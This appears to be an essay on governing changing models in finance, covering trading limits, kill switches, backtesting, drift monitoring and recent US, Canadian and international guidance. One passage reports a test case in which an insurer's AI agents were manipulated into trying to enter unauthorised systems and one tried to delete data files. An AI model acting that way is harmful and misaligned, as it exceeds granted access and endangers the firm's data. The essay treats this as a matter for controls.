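A bank that tests a vendor's credit model on its past borrowers learns how one version performed on one group. If the vendor replaces the model or borrowers' circumstances change, the result may no longer hold. Reading the model's weights wouldn't avoid this problem, because a new version has different weights. Firms and supervisors therefore need controls that work for any model, but some of these can take years to reveal a moderate fault.

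### A disclosure describes one version

Retraining can reverse a decision without any visible change to the software. On the three-factor scorecard described earlier, an applicant could reach 595 points, five above the pass mark, by using less than 30% of a card limit. Suppose the lender refits the scorecard to newer data, and low card use now earns 35 points instead of 45. The same applicant scores 585 and the lender refuses them, but anyone still relying on the old scorecard would expect an approval. Supervisors face the problem Kroll and colleagues warned of, because if an examination takes 12 weeks and the lender retrains every four, the findings will be about three versions out of date.

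Vendors can change a model without their clients noticing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Both versions are long obsolete. Vendors now often let clients stay on a fixed version, but usually only until the vendor retires it. A bank can also change how a language model behaves by giving it new instructions, documents or tools, none of which appear in the weights.

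The market can change while the model stays the same. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Publishing those models' weights would not have revealed this, because the weights had not changed.

Some disclosures, such as a description of a model's purpose, data sources and training method, can stay accurate through many rounds of retraining. A supervisor with a standing right of access can also inspect the model again after it changes. However, neither a description nor an audit trail alerts anyone when a model stops working.

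### Limits that ignore the model

A pre-trade control checks a trading program's orders before they reach the exchange and blocks any that exceed set limits. The European standard RTS 6 requires trading firms to limit each order's price, value and size, and the number of messages a program sends.

Suppose a share last traded at $40, and a firm blocks orders priced more than 10% away from that or worth more than $500,000. The firm would block an order to buy 5,000 shares at $52 because of its price, and an order to buy 15,000 at $41 because it would cost $615,000. An order to buy 5,000 at $41 would pass, whether it came from a neural network, a simple formula or a typing error. These checks use no information about the model, so they keep working after the firm retrains or replaces it.

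But a faulty program could send that last order 1,000 times and buy $205 million of shares without breaking either limit. A firm also needs a limit on the total, and it has to stop orders automatically, which Knight Capital's account limit did not do. The American market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a client past a preset credit threshold, or the broker past a preset capital threshold.

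The limits can go out of date even if nobody has changed the model, so someone has to review them. In a volatile market, a 10% price limit may block sensible orders, so staff widen it and may forget to narrow it afterwards, as happened at Citigroup.

Lenders can use similar controls. If a model normally approves 60% of applications, the lender could suspend automatic approvals when the daily rate passes 75%. It could also cap the size of each loan and the total that the model may lend in a day. These limits prevent a faulty model from quickly losing the bank a lot of money. They would not detect a model that wrongly refuses a few good applicants every day, or one that treats ethnic groups differently while its total approvals look normal.

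### Stopping a system that is already running

A kill switch lets a firm stop a system that has passed its other controls. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. RTS 7, the matching standard for exchanges, requires them to have their own switch, which is useful if the firm's computers have stopped responding. The switch must also block new orders, or the program may replace the cancelled ones.

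A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of index futures to protect against a market fall. If someone stops it between those steps, the firm holds unprotected shares, and a 5% fall in their price would cost it $500,000. The firm therefore needs a person who knows how to close the remaining positions by hand.

The person watching the alerts also needs permission to act without calling a meeting. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute its router kept trading. RTS 6 requires a firm's real-time alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, but that speed helps little if the person who sees them must find a senior manager before acting. An automatic trigger is faster, though it will sometimes stop a program that is working properly on a busy day, and traders who have had several false stops will ask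 for a looser setting.

With an AI agent, the firm has to withdraw the agent's access to other systems and find out which steps it has already completed. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report on AI practices, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An access control can refuse such a request whatever led the agent to make it, so staff don't have to interpret the agent's reasoning first.

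### Approving changes

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was over its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small percentage of days. The bank then approved a new model for the office. According to a US Senate investigation, the change cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million. The office's credit portfolio roughly tripled in the first three months of the year and later lost more than $6 billion.

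JPMorgan's task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets, which staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. Since the sum is twice the average, the error probably halved the measured volatility. The reviewers had also been under pressure to approve the model quickly.

Here, reading the formula would have caught a serious fault before the bank used the model. The case also suggests that a change deserves much closer reading if it halves the measured risk of an unchanged portfolio than if it barely alters that risk, particularly when the people proposing it have just exceeded their limit.

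A committee can't examine every version of a fraud model that retrains each night, but it can decide in advance which kinds of change need no further approval. For example, the bank could automatically release any new version that catches at least as many of last month's known frauds as the old one without blocking more legitimate payments. Adding a new source of data would still need a person's approval.

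The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as one if the provider specified it in the original assessment and documents. Europe's rules for banks' capital models are stricter, since the supervisor must approve each material change. RTS 6 requires firms to restrict a new trading program's orders, positions and markets when they first release it.

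### Watching the inputs and running a challenger

A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default. In the meantime, it can check whether new applicants resemble the people in its training data. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides applicants into bands and adds up, for all the bands,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 30% of applicants had low incomes when the lender built its model, 50% had middle incomes and 20% had high incomes. The shares are now 20%, 50% and 30%. In the population stability index, the low and high bands each contribute about 0.04 and the middle band contributes nothing, for a total of about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is no cause for concern.

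The index would miss the problem in the earlier example of a credit model trained when interest rates were low. The same kinds of people may still apply after rates rise, so the index, which only measures who applies, would stay close to zero even if more of them failed to repay. Early missed payments would reveal the problem sooner than full defaults.

The lender can also run a challenger, a second model that scores the same applicants but doesn't decide who gets a loan. Suppose the two models disagree on 600 of 10,000 applicants, including 300 whom the main model approves and the challenger would refuse. If 12% of those 300 later default, compared with 4% of other borrowers, the challenger's scores probably reflect a risk that the main model's scores don't.

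The lender learns nothing about the second group unless it lends to some of them. If it approved 100 at random and a tenth of them defaulted on loans of $2,000, the experiment would cost at most $20,000 in lost principal. Testing a challenger is therefore cheap for credit cards but expensive for mortgages, where the loans are much larger. Two models trained on the same years of data may also share a mistake, so they can agree and both be wrong.

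Comparing a new model with the existing one can prevent an unnecessary change as well as prompt a useful one. The FSB describes a large bank that expected a new machine-learning model to outperform the conventional one in its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and it was no more stable. The bank also found that the training data did not represent the data the model would receive in use.

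### Basel's count of bad days

The best-known rule for monitoring a model's results applies to the models banks use to set capital against trading losses. The Basel Committee introduced it in 1996. Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the next day's result should exceed only 1% of the time (99% coverage). If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. The supervisor looks at the number of exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year.

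A correct model should average 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions, but the number will vary by chance. If one day's result doesn't affect another's, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the true chance of an exception on any day, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The table compares a correct model with one whose true coverage is only 98%, so that it produces twice as many exceptions as it should. The multiplier, shown as the 1996 rule set it, determines how much capital the bank must hold for a given value-at-risk. Later versions of the rule keep the same zones but use different multipliers.

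| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance at 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Less than 0.1% | 3% |

A correct model has about an 11% chance of landing in the yellow or red zone by chance alone, while the faulty model has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Lowering the threshold from five exceptions to four would reduce the faulty model's chance of staying green to 26%, but it would also raise the correct model's chance of a false alarm to 24%.

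With a simple count of exceptions, only more data can reduce both kinds of error at once. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, an alarm at 15 exceptions would wrongly flag a correct model 8% of the time and miss the faulty one 10% of the time. Few trading models stay the same for that long. If a bank retrained its model every month, the four-year record would cover 48 versions, and the supervisor could not tell which of them were faulty.

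Large errors appear much faster. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model that halves its estimate of volatility will produce exceptions on about 12% of days instead of 1%, and should reach five exceptions after roughly 41 trading days. Even two months can be too long if traders use the low estimate to justify larger positions, as they could at JPMorgan.

When the count of exceptions is high, the supervisor still has to find out why. The Basel text lists four possible causes: a basic fault in the model or its data, a model that needs to be more precise, trading during the day that the estimate did not cover, and bad luck. During the pandemic, EU law let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from a deficiency in the model. To decide whether an exception qualified, someone had to examine the positions, the data and the model as well as the count.

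### What a clean record leaves out

Basel's rule doesn't account for the size of each exception. A bank whose losses exceed a $10 million estimate twice in a year stays in the green zone, even if it loses $500 million each time. Other tests do account for size, but they also require data from many bad days.

When losses are rare, there may be no bad days. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disastrous loss at 1% a year, when it is really 3%. The bank would have a 90% chance of avoiding the loss for ten years if the model were right, and would still have a 74% chance at the true rate. Ten years without the loss are therefore little evidence that the model is right.

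The best argument for looking inside a model is that an inspector can object to some faults before they cause a loss. For example, the model's price history might start after the last crisis, or the model might leave out the risk that a market will have no buyers. Such faults often appear in the documents and data, so an inspector can find many of them without the full code or weights. Inspectors can also miss faults, as happened with the German banks' approved credit models, so monitoring is still necessary after an inspection.

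### How new guidance deals with change

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, under which they were expected to review each model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance sets no fixed interval for reviews; their frequency depends instead on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. It describes the benefits of adequate documentation but doesn't include SR 11-7's test of what is adequate.

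The new guidance still gives monitoring a large role. Banks should check whether a model performs as expected when their products, clients, data or markets change. If the results differ too much from thresholds the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or replace the model. Banks normally validate a model before using it, but if an urgent need prevents this, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The Federal Reserve also accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, but still expects banks to compare the vendor's predictions with actual results.

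SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to govern such systems. It makes some sense not to write detailed guidance for a technology that may soon look different, but this leaves banks with the least help for the systems that change most. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An order router like Knight's would probably be excluded, even at a bank. Banks handle faults in such software through their ordinary technology controls.

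Canada has taken a broader approach. OSFI published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline covers banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. It applies to a model from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) wrote its May 2026 toolkit for supervisors rather than firms. The toolkit covers the whole life of an AI system and includes agentic AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Supervisors can choose which of its tools to use. IOSCO will next study how firms handle governance, disclosure and record-keeping, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory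 Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

| | Who it is for | Generative and agentic AI | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SR 26-2** | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Left out | Sets no enforceable standards |
| **Guideline E-23** | Canada's federally regulated financial institutions | Within a broad definition of AI | Not a statute, but OSFI supervises against it |
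| **IOSCO toolkit** | Securities supervisors | Included | Optional |
| **FSB practices** | Financial firms of all kinds | Included | Voluntary |

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB published its 12 final practices on 15 October 2026. As in the June draft, four cover the whole organisation and eight cover individual uses of AI. DIGIT reports that the FSB expanded the text on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The FSB still asks firms to favour explainable models where appropriate and to add controls where a model is hard to explain.

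In its June draft, the FSB suggested recording each system's purpose, data, limitations, dependencies and test results, and who is responsible for it. Firms using generative AI could also keep each version of their prompts, so that they can return to an earlier set-up if a change goes wrong. If a vendor controls the versions, the firm's contract should entitle it to timely information.

Some large banks already keep a central inventory with software that tracks approvals and connections between models, while others with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. Some banks also record which tools each agent can use. The most advanced banks certify an agent for defined tasks, so a team that wants to use it for something else can see that it isn't approved for that.

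The draft treated near-misses and shifts in data as reasons to re-examine a firm's controls, even if nobody had lost money. This is an important addition to counting losses, because the firm can learn from events that a backtest would ignore. The draft also recommended setting thresholds for acceptable performance before seeing the results. Otherwise, managers who want to keep a model may decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough.

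The FSB's draft position on explainability was that it "is not an end in itself but enables accountability". It could accept a less explainable model for some kinds of fraud detection, where the model may perform much better, but thought that decisions with a large effect on customers might require more explanation. Firms that cannot explain a model well could use compensating controls:

- stricter limits on what the model may do;
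- comparison with a challenger or another benchmark;
- tests with extreme inputs;
- tighter control of data;
- more validation before release;
- closer human checking afterwards.

These controls protect against different faults. A limit on loan size contains the damage from a bad credit model, but it won't reveal bias. A challenger may expose an unusual decision, while tests with extreme inputs can find conditions in which the model breaks down. Human checking is the least dependable control unless the firm measures how many errors the reviewers catch. Under the draft, firms were to consider a more explainable system, even one that performed worse, if the controls couldn't reduce the risk to a level they accepted. Without that instruction, a firm could justify any opaque model by adding another control.

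### Principles that someone can enforce

The FSB's practices are voluntary. The industry trade association GFMA (2026) asked for a principles-based approach and objected to practices or case studies becoming prescriptive. That concern has some basis, since Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that supervisors may come to use the practices as a benchmark. An examiner could then ask a small insurer why it lacks the central AI inventory that a global bank described in a case study.

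Flexible rules also suit changing technology. A rule that required Shapley values for every credit decision would tie lenders to a method with known weaknesses, and it would make little sense for an agent that completes a task in 20 steps. Better Markets, which usually wants stricter rules, still told the FSB that the practices were comprehensive and generally clear.

A supervisor can't easily prove that a firm's monitoring was not "appropriate". EthicAI, a British company that assesses firms' use of AI, wants the practices to be easier to test. More testable standards would bring it business, but the criticism is fair.

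The American guidance shows how weak a principle can become. The agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who finds that a bank has stopped monitoring a model must show more than a departure from the guidance, and may have to wait until the risk is serious. SR 11-7 was not law either, though banks generally treated it as something examiners expected them to follow.

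A rule can be specific without dictating how a model works. Basel's count of exceptions has applied to several generations of trading models because it uses only their predictions and results. RTS 6 requires a limit on order value but lets each firm choose the figure, so the rule can apply to programs that didn't exist when regulators wrote it. Supervisors could also require firms to record the version behind every decision, set performance thresholds before release, and test each kill switch at least once a year. An examiner could check each of these without understanding the model, and firms could still choose their own models and explanation methods.

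A firm could still comply with such rules in form only, by setting a threshold so loose that no model would ever cross it, just as a broker can set an order limit too high to stop anything. The supervisor would have to judge whether the thresholds were sensible, and could require the firm to explain them in writing when it set them. That explanation would make the Mills Review's call for firms to keep testing after launch easier to enforce, because the supervisor could compare what the manager promised to watch with what the manager did when the results changed.
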